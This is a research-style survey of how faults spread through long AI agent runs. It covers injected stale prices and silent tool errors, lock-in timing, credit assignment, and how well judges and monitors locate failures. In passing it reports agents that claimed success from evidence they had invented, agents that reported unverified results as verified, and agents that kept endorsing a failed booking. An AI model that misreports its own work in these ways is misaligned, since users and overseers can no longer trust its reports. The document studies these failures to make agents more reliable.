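The steps that matter are often those between a fault and an irreversible action, which may come well before the end of the run. In the refund run, the agent pays at step 23. If it has a 10% chance of noticing a false price at each step, a false price that arrives at step 16 has a 53% chance of going unnoticed until the payment, and one that arrives at step 21 has a 90% chance. After the payment, the error is harder to repair. In real tasks, lock-in tends to happen at particular steps like this one, whereas the model spreads it evenly across steps.

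The repairs that Duan and colleagues recorded give a rough idea of realistic rates. Agents repaired about half of their errors, as the model predicts when recovery and lock-in are equally likely. The median repair time of two steps implies that r and q are each about 0.15 to 0.25. These rates are higher than those in the table, so the period near the end when late faults are especially harmful would be shorter. But constant rates that high would almost never produce a repair after 78 steps. Real errors are probably a mixture of many that agents fix almost at once and others that they fix slowly or not at all. Some errors also count as unrepaired only because the run ended too soon.

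The model also leaves out self-conditioning. If errors that remain in the history make later mistakes more likely, the recovery rate falls as errors accumulate, and an early error does more harm than the table suggests unless the agent repairs it quickly.

### Experiments that move the error

The most direct test is to put the same error at different steps. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with short school mathematics problems in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*. They took correct solutions, changed a number or an operator in one step, and asked Qwen2.5-7B to continue. In four-step solutions, a wrong number lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points at step 2, 30 at step 3 and 52 at step 4. The pattern resembles the column without lock-in, where the agent repairs early errors but runs out of time to repair late ones.

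However, an appendix to the same paper gives drops of 60, 60 and 62 points for wrong numbers at steps 2, 3 and 4. These drops are almost equal, as they would be if the model never corrected an error. The two sets of results lead to opposite conclusions about timing, so the experiment is weak evidence that late errors are worse. An error in the last step of a calculation is also nearly the same as a wrong answer, while the last steps of an agent run may only be cleanup. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, and it had no tools to check its work.

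Lee found no relationship between the time of an agent's first off-path call and whether the run succeeded (a correlation of −0.02). Successful and failed runs used similar sets of tools for the first half and clearly differed only near the end. Lee concludes that runs fail through gradual drift rather than a single early mistake. But Lee measured only which tools the agent used. An agent that reads the wrong price with the right tool still counts as on-path, so an early quiet fault could make the run fail without affecting the measure.

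Some results from injected faults suggest the opposite. MapCoder's steep loss after a single early fault shows strong lock-in. An agent that works in a loop and can reread its files has more chances to recover from the same fault.

### Where fatal errors begin

Another way to check the model is to look at where the errors that cause runs to fail occur. If agents could repair every error given enough time, runs would fail only when an error came too late to repair. With the rates used above, that error would typically begin at about step 94 of a failed 100-step run. If agents could never repair an error, the first one in a failed run would come at a median of about step 38.

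In the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the error began earlier still, at a median of 18% of the way through, which left plenty of time to repair it. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, but the agents acted on that evidence in only 7. They responded to a suspected problem in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the wrong state. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

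These findings are compatible with the high repair rate that Duan and colleagues report, because Wang, Wen and colleagues looked only at failed runs, which excludes errors that an agent repaired on the way to success. They also asked for the earliest fault whose effects reached the failure, which favours early steps. An agent that gets stuck may also keep repeating the same steps, which lengthens the run and makes the original error look earlier as a percentage of the run's length.

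The errors also mostly differed from those a tester injects. In 40 runs the error began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, and in 25 it began with something an agent made up. Only 8 began with a fault in a tool's interface or the environment. The early median is therefore good evidence that a bad plan can last for a whole run, but not that the effects of an early timeout will.

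Annotators also disagree about where a failure started. In 88 of the runs, people had already marked a decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The language model placed the origin at that same step in 40 runs and within one step of it in 52. It placed the origin earlier in 37 runs, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. Agreement to within one step was 66% on the set with shorter runs and 45% on the set with longer runs.

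Some of this disagreement comes from the definitions. When the model chose an earlier step than people did, the plan usually contained a mistaken assumption that the decisive step then acted on. When the model chose a later step, the one people had marked was usually a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure. The measured drops in a coding agent's chance of success also came fairly early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and this measurement doesn't rely on an annotator's judgement.

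### How failure grows with task length

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that agents' success rates often held up fairly well when tasks were first lengthened, then dropped sharply as they grew longer. If errors compounded independently, success rates would instead fall fastest at first and then level off. The study's benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens short tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. The drop came early on websites and later on operating systems and databases.

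The robot tasks show the steepest decline.

| Model | Shortest tasks | Second level | Third level | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

If each level had added one independent subtask as easy as the first, GPT-5 would still have succeeded on about 74% of the longest tasks, so a constant error rate can't explain most of the fall. Part of the explanation is that the agent writes a complete plan before the arms move. It can't see that a cube has fallen and pick it up again, so its recovery rate during execution is zero. A longer plan is probably also harder to write correctly. The percentages are consistent with only nine tasks per level, each attempted three times, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

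The choice of starting tasks affects the other curves. For websites and operating systems, Wang, Bai and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved perfectly in a first run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would make the short tasks look easier than they were and exaggerate the first drop. The models date from 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer tasks before their success rate collapses.

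A larger comparison shows that the decline depends on the kind of task as well as its length. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit for finished parts. As the tasks got longer, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Much of the document work is converting and merging files, where a mistake in one part may leave the others intact. In a software task, later changes often depend on earlier ones.

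A single deviation can do less harm in a longer task. Lee found that leaving the usual path was more closely linked to failure on short tasks than on long ones (a correlation of −0.25 between task length and the size of the effect), and suggests that longer tasks give agents more opportunities to correct course. A tester who compares a fault at step 10 of a 20-step task with one at step 10 of a 100-step task therefore changes both the task and the time available for repair.

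## What happens when a fault stays hidden for many steps?

Engineers of dependable computers have long studied the delay between a fault and its detection. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. Shin and Lee split the delay into fault latency, the time from the fault to the first error, and error latency, the time from that error to its detection.

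In computer memory, for example, a bit stuck at zero causes no error until a program tries to store a one there, and the error then stays hidden until something reads the bit. On a working machine, nobody can see when either the fault or the error begins. Chillarege (1986), in *Fault and Error Latency Under Real Workload*, therefore recorded the normal activity of a VAX 11/780 computer, simulated faults on the recording, and worked out when the machine would have discovered each error. Latency depended strongly on the workload. Chillarege and Iyer (1989), in *An experimental study of memory fault latency*, used data from the same kind of machine to plot how long stuck bits stay dormant. Long delays also let errors accumulate, so that several can be discovered almost together. Mitra, Iyer and Sloan (1988) studied this problem in a machine with several processors in *Measurement-Based Analysis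 of Multiple Errors and Near-Coincident Fault Discovery*.

For an agent, the natural unit is the step:

fault latency = step of first use − step of injection

error latency = step of detection − step of first use

Latency also depends on the workload. A wrong price has a short fault latency if the agent needs it on the next step and a long one if the agent needs it only at checkout. A dropped write that falsely reports success has no fault latency, because the record is wrong immediately, but its error latency can last for the rest of the run.

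### A stale price

Suppose an agent at a furniture shop handles an order for ten chairs in 35 steps. The price lookup returns last month's price.

| Step | What happens | Where the wrong price is now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agent looks up the chair and gets $40, though the price is now $46 | The agent's context |
| 12 | It writes a quote for $400 | The quote file |
| 20 | It opens the product page to find the delivery size, and the page also shows $46 | No change |
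| 24 | It checks the arithmetic in the quote, which is correct | No change |
| 30 | It charges the customer's card $400 | The payment record |
| 33 | It compares the payment with the quote, and they match | No change |
| 35 | It closes the order, $60 short | The shop's accounts |

The fault latency is seven steps. If the agent notices the contradiction at step 20, the error latency is eight steps and the repair is a small edit to a file. The checks at steps 24 and 33 can't find the error, because each compares one copy of the wrong price with another.

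Where a wrong value is stored affects how hard it is to catch. While a wrong price of $40 is in the agent's context, it appears beside the lookup that produced it, so the agent can see where it came from. Notes and summaries often keep the number but lose its source and date. Once the price is in a file or database, other agents can read it, and it can remain there after the run ends.

In the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues had a model annotate, the error stayed in one part of the system in only 10. It typically began as one agent's belief, passed to another agent in a message, and then shaped an action. In the runs with numbered steps, the median distance from origin to symptom was 5.5 steps, but the mean was 17.9 and the maximum 126. Made-up facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps, and misread observations after 8.5. According to the model's annotations, returning the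 agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the restored agent would have repeated the same faulty plan or instructions.

### Decisive error, lock-in and first visible sign

The most detailed timing data come from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, who studied coding agents that work through a command line. They combined seven models with three agent programs and kept 1,794 complete runs on 89 tasks, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run and settled every label. They marked three moments in the failed runs:

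- **Decisive error:** the error that determined the eventual failure, judged with hindsight. It need not be the first error in the run.
- **Lock-in:** the point after which the agent made no successful correction.
- **First visible sign:** the first output that showed something was wrong, if there was one.

In runs with a median length of 27 steps, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, which is the time the agent had to recover. Lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error in 39% of failed runs and more than ten steps later in 20%. Testers can't use the five steps between the two medians as a typical deadline, because the difference between two medians need not match the median gap within a run. A visible sign can also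 come before lock-in, while the agent can still act on it.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent took the silence as success. By step 6 it had committed itself to the wrong directory, where it went on to write every page. The first error message came at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository. A person could presumably still have moved the files then. Lock-in describes what the agent did in the recorded run, so it doesn't prove that recovery was impossible. Showing that it was would require continuing the run many times from the same point, as Shen, Tang and colleagues did.

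The agents themselves caused most of these errors. External obstacles accounted for 8.8% of the decisive errors, while acting on an unchecked assumption accounted for 30.7%. An injected stale price is a fault in the environment, but it also leaves the agent reasoning sensibly from a false belief. The gaps are therefore a reasonable guide to how long such a belief can last, but a weaker guide to how often an injected fault would create one.

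Errors were common in successful runs too, and agents recovered from at least one in 71% of those runs. Recovery took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for the unsuccessful attempts in failed runs. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But in 92% of successful runs the agent responded to at least one signal before lock-in, compared with 37% of failed runs.

That contrast probably overstates the benefit of responding. An agent that makes a serious error has to correct it to succeed, so sorting runs by outcome puts most of the good responses in the successful group. Some failed runs also involved tasks the agent couldn't have completed however it responded. Still, signals appeared at a similar rate in both groups, so a lack of warnings doesn't explain most of the failures.

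After lock-in, only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly. In 24%, the agent mainly tried to fix the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point claimed success based on evidence it had invented, nearly always at or after lock-in. An agent's own final report is therefore poor evidence that a hidden fault did no harm, and the last step is not much better evidence. *Locating Hidden Failures* labels each step of its coding and computer-use runs as correct or incorrect, and 84.1% of its failed runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

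Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an outside monitor could catch failures early. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run and judged whether it had already passed lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it found only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given just the task's name. Giving it the task's requirements raised that to 28.8%. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. The monitor's median warning time before lock-in was zero steps. A hidden error is hard to recognise without knowing what should have been true, but someone who injected the fault has that information.

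### Could the agent have known?

If the product page also showed $40, an agent with no other source could not discover that the price was stale, so charging $400 would not show whether it can detect faults. He and colleagues therefore include a fault in SSCBench only if the agent could use its normal tools to find contradicting evidence before it first relies on the false information. The evidence must concern the same item and the same moment, come from a source at least as authoritative, be independent of the fault, and be sufficient given what the agent already knows. The quote file in the chair example is not independent, because its price came from the faulty lookup.

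The agent may not see the evidence of an admitted fault, because it chooses what to read. Let Tₑ be the step at which the contradicting evidence arrives and Tₛ the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact. For the dropped booking change, 141 runs by five models divide as follows.

| Evidence arrives | Runs | Agent relied on the false success | Of these, still endorsed it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
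| Before use (Tₑ < Tₛ) | 57 | 17 | 14 |
| After use (Tₑ > Tₛ) | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| Never | 57 | 57 | No evidence to prompt a correction |

Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs (72%), but that rate overstates how often they ignored evidence. When the evidence arrived in time, the rate was 30%. In the other 84 runs, the agents didn't check before they spoke or acted. Training could address this weakness by teaching them to read records back. An agent that reads the unchanged booking and still reports success needs instead to learn to use what it has read.

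The three groups also contain different models, so the table doesn't show that earlier evidence would have changed the outcome in any given run. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence before use in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro saw it in none of its 30. When He and colleagues removed the tool's cue to read the booking back, agents did so in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61 of 115. After this change, no agent saw the evidence before use, and agents relied on the false report in all 115 runs.

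A fair test needs evidence of the fault that the agent could find, but SSCBench requires that evidence to appear before the faulty information is first used, which is stricter than a shop would need. In the chair example, the product page at step 20 comes after the quote at step 12 but ten steps before the charge. SSCBench would class this evidence as late, although the agent could still prevent any cost to the shop. A tester should therefore record the first irreversible action as well as the first use. He and colleagues similarly distinguish between preventing an error, revising a belief and repairing damage. In 26 of the 27 runs with late evidence, the agent no longer endorsed the false success at the end, but that alone doesn't show that it corrected the booking.

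### How often agents pass a wrong value on

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do with a wrong value. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and the agent must search for the tools it needs. The test software replaces some useful tools with faulty ones but always leaves at least one way to finish the task. A faulty tool may return an error message, return a wrong value with no warning, or do something other than what the agent wanted.

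Liu and colleagues counted a value as reused when the agent passed it as an argument to a later tool call. Across four models, agents reused the value after 42.2% of the silent faults they encountered, with rates of 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. The rate was zero after explicit error messages, partly because an error message doesn't contain a value to reuse. Some agents kept searching for tools that would have come after the failed call, so even an explicit error didn't always make them abandon the plan.

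When only one route to the answer remained, silent faults also lowered accuracy more than error messages or misleading tools did in all four models. This supports the view that reuse is harmful, because Liu and colleagues kept the set of blocked tools fixed and changed only how the replacements behaved. However, the experiment doesn't measure long latency, because it records whether the agent reused a value but not how many steps later. The software also rejects calls that contain values from untrusted tools, whereas a real payment service would accept the $400 charge. One of the paper's wrong values, a refund status of "tuna", is also much easier to doubt than last month's price.

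### When the reward comes long after the cause

Hidden faults make it harder to decide which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose a developer trains the furniture agent on eight rollouts of the chair order, all with the stale price. In two of them, the agent notices the $46 on the product page and charges the right amount. The mean reward is 0.25, so each successful rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. As in the refund example, every step gets the advantage of its whole rollout, so even the sound steps in a failed rollout get −0.58.

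Some of this misplaced blame cancels out. If the agent looks up the customer in all eight rollouts, that action gets two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which add up to about zero. Harmless choices that differ between rollouts by chance may not cancel. Suppose each of the other 34 steps involves such a choice between two equally good options. The chance is then 23% that, for at least one step, one option appears in every successful rollout and the other in every failed one. That choice would be indistinguishable from the decision that mattered within this group of rollouts. In a ten-step run the chance would be 7%. Sixteen rollouts with the same success rate would lower the 35-step figure to about 0.1%, at twice the computation, but partial matches would still add noise.

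The runs that Zhao and colleagues studied suggest that a penalty for failure could fall on many steps that don't deserve it. In a 27-step failure with the decisive error at step 7, six steps come before the error and twenty after it. Some of the later steps deserve the penalty, for instance if the agent ignores a warning, but many are competent work based on a false assumption, such as writing good web pages in the wrong directory.

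### Using what the injector knows

When an error occurs naturally, someone has to work out afterwards where it began. With an injected fault, the step, the true value and the false value are known from the start. The simplest way to use this information is to log it, along with when the agent first uses the false value and when any contradicting evidence arrives. A trainer could then leave the first five steps of the chair order out of the training update, since the agent couldn't have reacted to a price it hadn't seen.

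The agent's mistake came later than the fault, though. At step 5 the agent called the right tool. Its mistake came at step 12, if it should have confirmed the price before quoting it, or at step 20, when it did not act on the evidence. He and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the first step at which an agent wrongly relied on an injected fact. The model named the exact step in 34% of cases from the run alone, and in 49% when they also told it what the fault was and what would contradict it. The best method they tried reached 51%. A trainer who put the whole penalty on the step that such a judge names would therefore be wrong about half the time. Spreading the penalty over the steps between the first use and the irreversible action, here steps 12 to 30, would be safer.

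The injector can also place a check later in the run. Just before the charge at step 30, the test software could compare the amount with the current price and give part of the reward then, five steps before the end. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) recommends checks on individual steps because monitoring only the final result reveals an early error only after the task has failed. Wang and colleagues' annotations suggest that checking beliefs against the environment before acting would have addressed 43% of the failures they studied, though they didn't rerun the agents to confirm this.

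A visible check, such as a prompt to confirm the price, also gives the agent the evidence it needs for the test to be fair. But the agent may learn to wait for the prompt. Read-backs collapsed when He and colleagues removed their cue, which shows how much agents can depend on one. A developer could show the prompt in only some rollouts, while always keeping the true price somewhere the agent can find it.

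A more direct approach is to reward the agent for reporting the fault. The obvious danger is that it learns to report everything. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* deals with this problem in training Scout, a small model that reads finished runs and marks each step as correct or incorrect. For a failed run, the reward is

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

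Here R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout marks as correct, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it marks as incorrect. If a model marks every step correct, or every step incorrect, the product of the two is zero, whereas their average would be 0.5. The product also stays at zero until Scout finds a mistake, so without the second term, a group in which no attempt found one would have no variation in reward.

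An injector could use the same product to score the acting agent without human labels. In the chair order, one observation is false and the other 34 are sound. An agent that questions the stale price and three sound results would score 1 × 31/34, or 0.91. That score is high for an agent that raises three false alarms per order, so a developer might want to penalize them more heavily.

The score should also include runs without faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, injected one-step faults into a simulated support desk and asked a language model to judge the runs from only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The model flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. The text it read was the same with or without these faults, so it couldn't have detected them, and its flags were false alarms. When Mohammadi told the same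 model to check every step, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs.

An agent can notice a mistake and still fail the task. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Coding agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests revealed what they had missed. An agent should therefore earn a reward for reporting the stale price on top of the reward for charging the right amount. The reporting reward should be larger at step 20, when the agent can still correct the quote, than at step 33, when the customer has already paid.

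## Do language-model agents notice an error wherever it appears in their context?

An agent usually has to notice an error before it can repair it. A language model works from the text in its context, which consists of the task, its own earlier steps and the results its tools have returned. Moving a fault from the start of a run to the end can change three things at once: the length of the context before the fault, the distance between the error and the step that uses or contradicts it, and the form in which the error appears.

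In the refund run, a false price at step 16 has 15 steps of context before it, and the invoice that contradicts it arrives three steps later. If the tester moves the false price to step 37, during the final checks, the context before it is more than twice as long, and the invoice is already 18 steps back. The fault may also take a different form, because agents often call different tools late in a task than they do early on. If agents missed the later fault more often, the tester couldn't tell which of these changes was responsible.

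### Finding a fact and noticing a contradiction

The best-known work on position is about recall. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that language models used a relevant passage best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle. The models it tested are now several generations old.

A recall test also tells the model what to look for. An agent that can answer "what price did the lookup return at step 16?" may still never compare that price with the invoice, because nobody asks it to. To notice the false price, the agent has to recall the first number if it is far back, connect it with the second, see that they conflict and decide which one to trust.

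Wang and colleagues had a model annotate failed multi-agent runs, and the results partly separate failures of recall from failures of comparison. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, which could be either kind of failure. In another 19, an agent explicitly acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged, so better recall would not have helped. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

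Searching a finished run for its decisive mistake falls between recall and noticing, because the model is told that there is a mistake but not what it looks like. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave failed runs from several sets of tasks to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked them to identify the exact step where the decisive mistake occurred. The last column below shows the approximate score from picking a step at random.

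| Failed runs | Average steps | Average accuracy of the seven models | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions, automatically assembled teams | 9 | 40% | 11% |
| Research questions, GAIA | 29 | 30% | 3% |
| Customer service, τ²-Bench | 29 | 46% | 3% |
| Research questions, hand-built team | 52 | 18% | 2% |
| Web shopping | 52 | 22% | 2% |
| Household tasks | 60 | 13% | 2% |
| Software, SWE-Bench Pro | 120 | 14% | 1% |

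Accuracy is clearly lower on long runs, but length is only part of the reason. The GAIA and τ²-Bench runs are equally long, yet the models scored 16 points higher on one than on the other. A longer run also has more steps to choose from and more mistakes. Qi and colleagues annotated 50 runs in detail and found 7.6 local errors per run, and the agents later repaired 62% of the non-decisive ones. Compared with guessing, the models did better on the 120-step runs than on the 9-step ones. The prompts also cut off text that was too long, so a model may not have seen all of a long run.

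*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that the strongest of six judges found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, and that accuracy fell as runs got longer.

*TrajAudit* (2026) reports that its tool for diagnosing failed coding runs found the decisive error in 19–26% of cases when the error was in the first fifth of the run, and in 54–57% when it was around the middle. An early mistake leaves no visible change from good work to bad, because all the later work builds on it. But early mistakes are also more often planning mistakes, which are hard to see at any position. Nobody tested the same error at different positions, and a tool that reads the whole run afterwards has an advantage over an agent that is still in the middle of it.

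### Longer histories and greater distances

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests how a growing conversation history affects a model in the middle of a task. In its benchmark, CDR-Stream, a model tracks a changing situation over 100 turns, each with an exact answer, and the difficulty is adjusted to each model. Accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when the model saw the full conversation, but held up when a correct, solver-checked summary of the current situation replaced the conversation.

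The summary is shorter than the conversation and contains none of the model's earlier mistakes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of those mistakes. The addition experiment by Sinha and colleagues suggests that the mistakes matter more than the length. A late fault may therefore be harder to notice in a run that already contains small mistakes than in an equally long run without any.

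Old context can also help, because it may hold the evidence that exposes an error. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a separate memory of its plan and of facts it has verified, and treats that memory as authoritative. The researchers altered entries at different points of runs that had otherwise succeeded:

- When they changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent adopted the false plan and followed it to the end.
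- When they changed a fact several steps after the agent had verified it, the agent often noticed, since the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation.
- When they changed a fact that the agent had stored before it cleared its conversation history, the agent never recovered.

These trials were informal, with no published rates, and the altered entries differed in kind as well as in timing. Still, the later of the first two changes was easier to catch, the opposite of what a simple rule about long contexts would predict. Detection depended on whether the agent could still see something to compare the entry with. In the refund run, a false price at step 37 is easy to check if the invoice is still in the agent's context and much harder if the agent's software has dropped it to save space.

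Distance alone has been studied less. *PAIR* (2026) trains a reward model to score an agent's turns from the agent's internal activations, and varies the number of turns between a corrupted turn and the one being scored. Signs of the corruption weaken with distance in the hidden states, the numbers that encode what the model currently treats as true. After several sound turns, those states become more consistent with the corrupted account. Signals from the model's attention, which reflect how it uses earlier text, depend less on distance. The weaker sign in the hidden states is a plausible reason for agents to stop questioning an old error, but *PAIR* measures how well a reward model can detect the corruption, and an agent may not act on a signal present in its own activations.

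### Loud and quiet faults

The effect of an error's form is much better documented. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which agents handle jobs such as managing files, trading and booking travel over several user turns. Three of the four faults caused visible failures: a timeout, a missing tool, and a parameter that the tool no longer recognised. With the fourth, the call succeeded, but the test software changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Each fault fired at most once, and later calls worked normally.

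Kraishan's midpoint rule injected faults early because it counted user turns, and agents usually make more calls than there are turns. In a task with T turns, the rule placed the fault in the first suitable call at or after step T/2, rounded down, and 42% of faults fired at step 1 or 2. Excluding trials in which a planned fault never fired left 1,694 trials, including 384 with no planned fault.

A language model then read the affected call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It wasn't told which trials had faults. Its labels matched a human coder's in 86% of the cases both labelled.

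| What the tool returned | Agent reported a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

The last row matters because some agents would have reported a problem anyway. If they do so equally often when a value is wrong, the share that noticed because of the quiet fault is

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44%

and the same calculation for loud faults gives 88%. This is only approximate, partly because the figure for correct results comes from the midpoint of fault-free runs, while most faults fired earlier.

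Timing doesn't explain the gap between loud and quiet faults. Timeouts, which are loud, and wrong values, which are quiet, both fired at a median of step 2, and agents noticed 91.6% of the timeouts. The other two loud faults fired at a median of step 5, and agents noticed 91.2% of each. A delay of about three steps therefore made no visible difference to how often agents noticed loud faults, though this is little evidence about the effect of a thirty-step delay.

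Kraishan also compared three reasoning models, which think at length before they act, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about as often. Most of the difference in noticing came from the Qwen pair, with a gap of 16.6 points, while the DeepSeek gap of 4 points could easily be chance. A model that noticed a fault but didn't mention it also counted as not noticing. These were 2025 models with a small thinking budget, so the result is a poor guide to current reasoning models.

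Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found a similar gap with newer models. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, and most of the tasks can be completed in more than one way. Each fault affects either a preset tool or whichever tool the agent picks from a group that can do the same job. The fault either disappears on a retry or lasts for the rest of the run. The table shows how often nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, responded correctly to a fault they encountered. A prompt had warned the models beforehand that tools might fail.

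| | Fault disappears on a retry | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong value, no message | 28% | 18% |

These are recovery rates, so they combine noticing a fault with knowing what to do next. The first column gives the clearer comparison because one retry fixes both kinds of fault, so the 54-point gap is probably mostly due to differences in noticing. Many of the wrong values were absurd, such as results that broke the laws of physics or contradicted themselves, so a stale but believable price should be even harder to notice.

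Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success when tools worked, but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery from faults.

### Telling the agent to check

A prompt warning, one possible remedy if agents trust tools too much, did not clearly improve detection in one pair of models. Kraishan added a line to their prompt asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points in the ordinary model and 2.5 points in the reasoning model, both small enough to be due to chance. Detection of quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

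An earlier paper, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), had found that warning a model about tool errors could greatly improve its accuracy. The experiment gave five models arithmetic problems together with the output of a broken calculator, which changed a digit, the size of the number or its sign. One version of the prompt added that the tool could sometimes be wrong and asked the model to verify the output. When the models reasoned step by step, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, already at 86% and 93%, gained only two or three points.

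Kraishan suggests that the results differ because the arithmetic models judged a single output, whereas the agents had to spot an anomaly while carrying out a plan. This is probably not the whole explanation, because in ToolMaze a warning helped some models in the middle of multi-step tasks. For quiet faults that a retry would fix, the warning raised task success from 7% to 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 6% to 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9%.

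The wording may matter more. Both successful prompts stated outright that tools could be wrong. ToolMaze's also told the agent to check for missing fields and unreasonable values, and added that there might be another way to do the task. Kraishan's line asked for a check but gave no reason to doubt the tool. An agent with no expectation about a fuel level or a share price has nothing to compare the result with, and an absurd value is easier to reject than one that is 30% too high. The choice of model also matters, and Kraishan tried the line on only one model family.

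A warning does harm if it makes an agent doubt everything. When Sun, Min and colleagues asked models only whether to accept or reject the calculator's output, warnings made the smaller models more likely to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. Agents may also come to depend on the warning, as they did on He and colleagues' read-back cue.

### The same error in another place in the conversation

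Each message in a conversation with a language model has a role, such as user, model or tool, and the role of the message that contains an error can matter even if the error's wording stays the same. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters just after a failed call. The right response was to retry, to correct the call, or to stop and tell the user, depending on the error. The error either stayed in the tool's message or reappeared as a note in a user message. The researchers also varied whether the failed call stayed in the history and whether the model received a sentence of guidance on what to do.

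In their first study, five of six models usually failed to retry when the tool's message reported a temporary error, while the sixth always retried. When a note replaced the failed call and its result, the same five nearly always did the right thing, even without guidance. Evidently, a model can respond badly to an error because of how it receives the message, even when that message is the newest item in its context.

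Removing the failed call had a serious side effect in Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after errors it could not fix, and stopped in none of 60 cases even when the note told it not to call any tool again. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when a new user message followed the failed call. Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of the time with the original conversation, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the call kept and a new message added. For most other models, removing the failed call made little difference.

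At 30 places in real coding sessions, keeping the failed call and adding a note with guidance produced the right next action 34 percentage points more often than leaving the conversation unchanged. Some of that gain comes from the guidance, which reveals the answer. Over whole tasks, a version that had to detect errors itself raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14 percentage points for the smaller models and 11 for the larger ones. It had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks, possibly because one better step often doesn't change how a long task ends.

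These experiments change the role and surroundings of an error that has just happened, but don't move it further back in the context. They are therefore evidence only about how an error's presentation affects whether agents notice it, and only for loud faults. Woo and colleagues also describe an experiment on mathematics and logic problems in which the same false claim appeared either in the model's own reasoning or in another role. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 points more often when it was not presented as their own thought. A false price may likewise become harder to question once the agent has repeated it in its own notes, however far back it first appeared.

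### Does noticing lead to recovery?

In Kraishan's trials, agents recovered in 55.6% of the cases where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of the cases where they did not. This raw comparison is misleading because the quiet fault was both the hardest to notice and one of the least harmful. It altered only what the agent read, and an agent counted as having recovered if it ended with the same records as a run without a fault, even if it told the user a wrong number.

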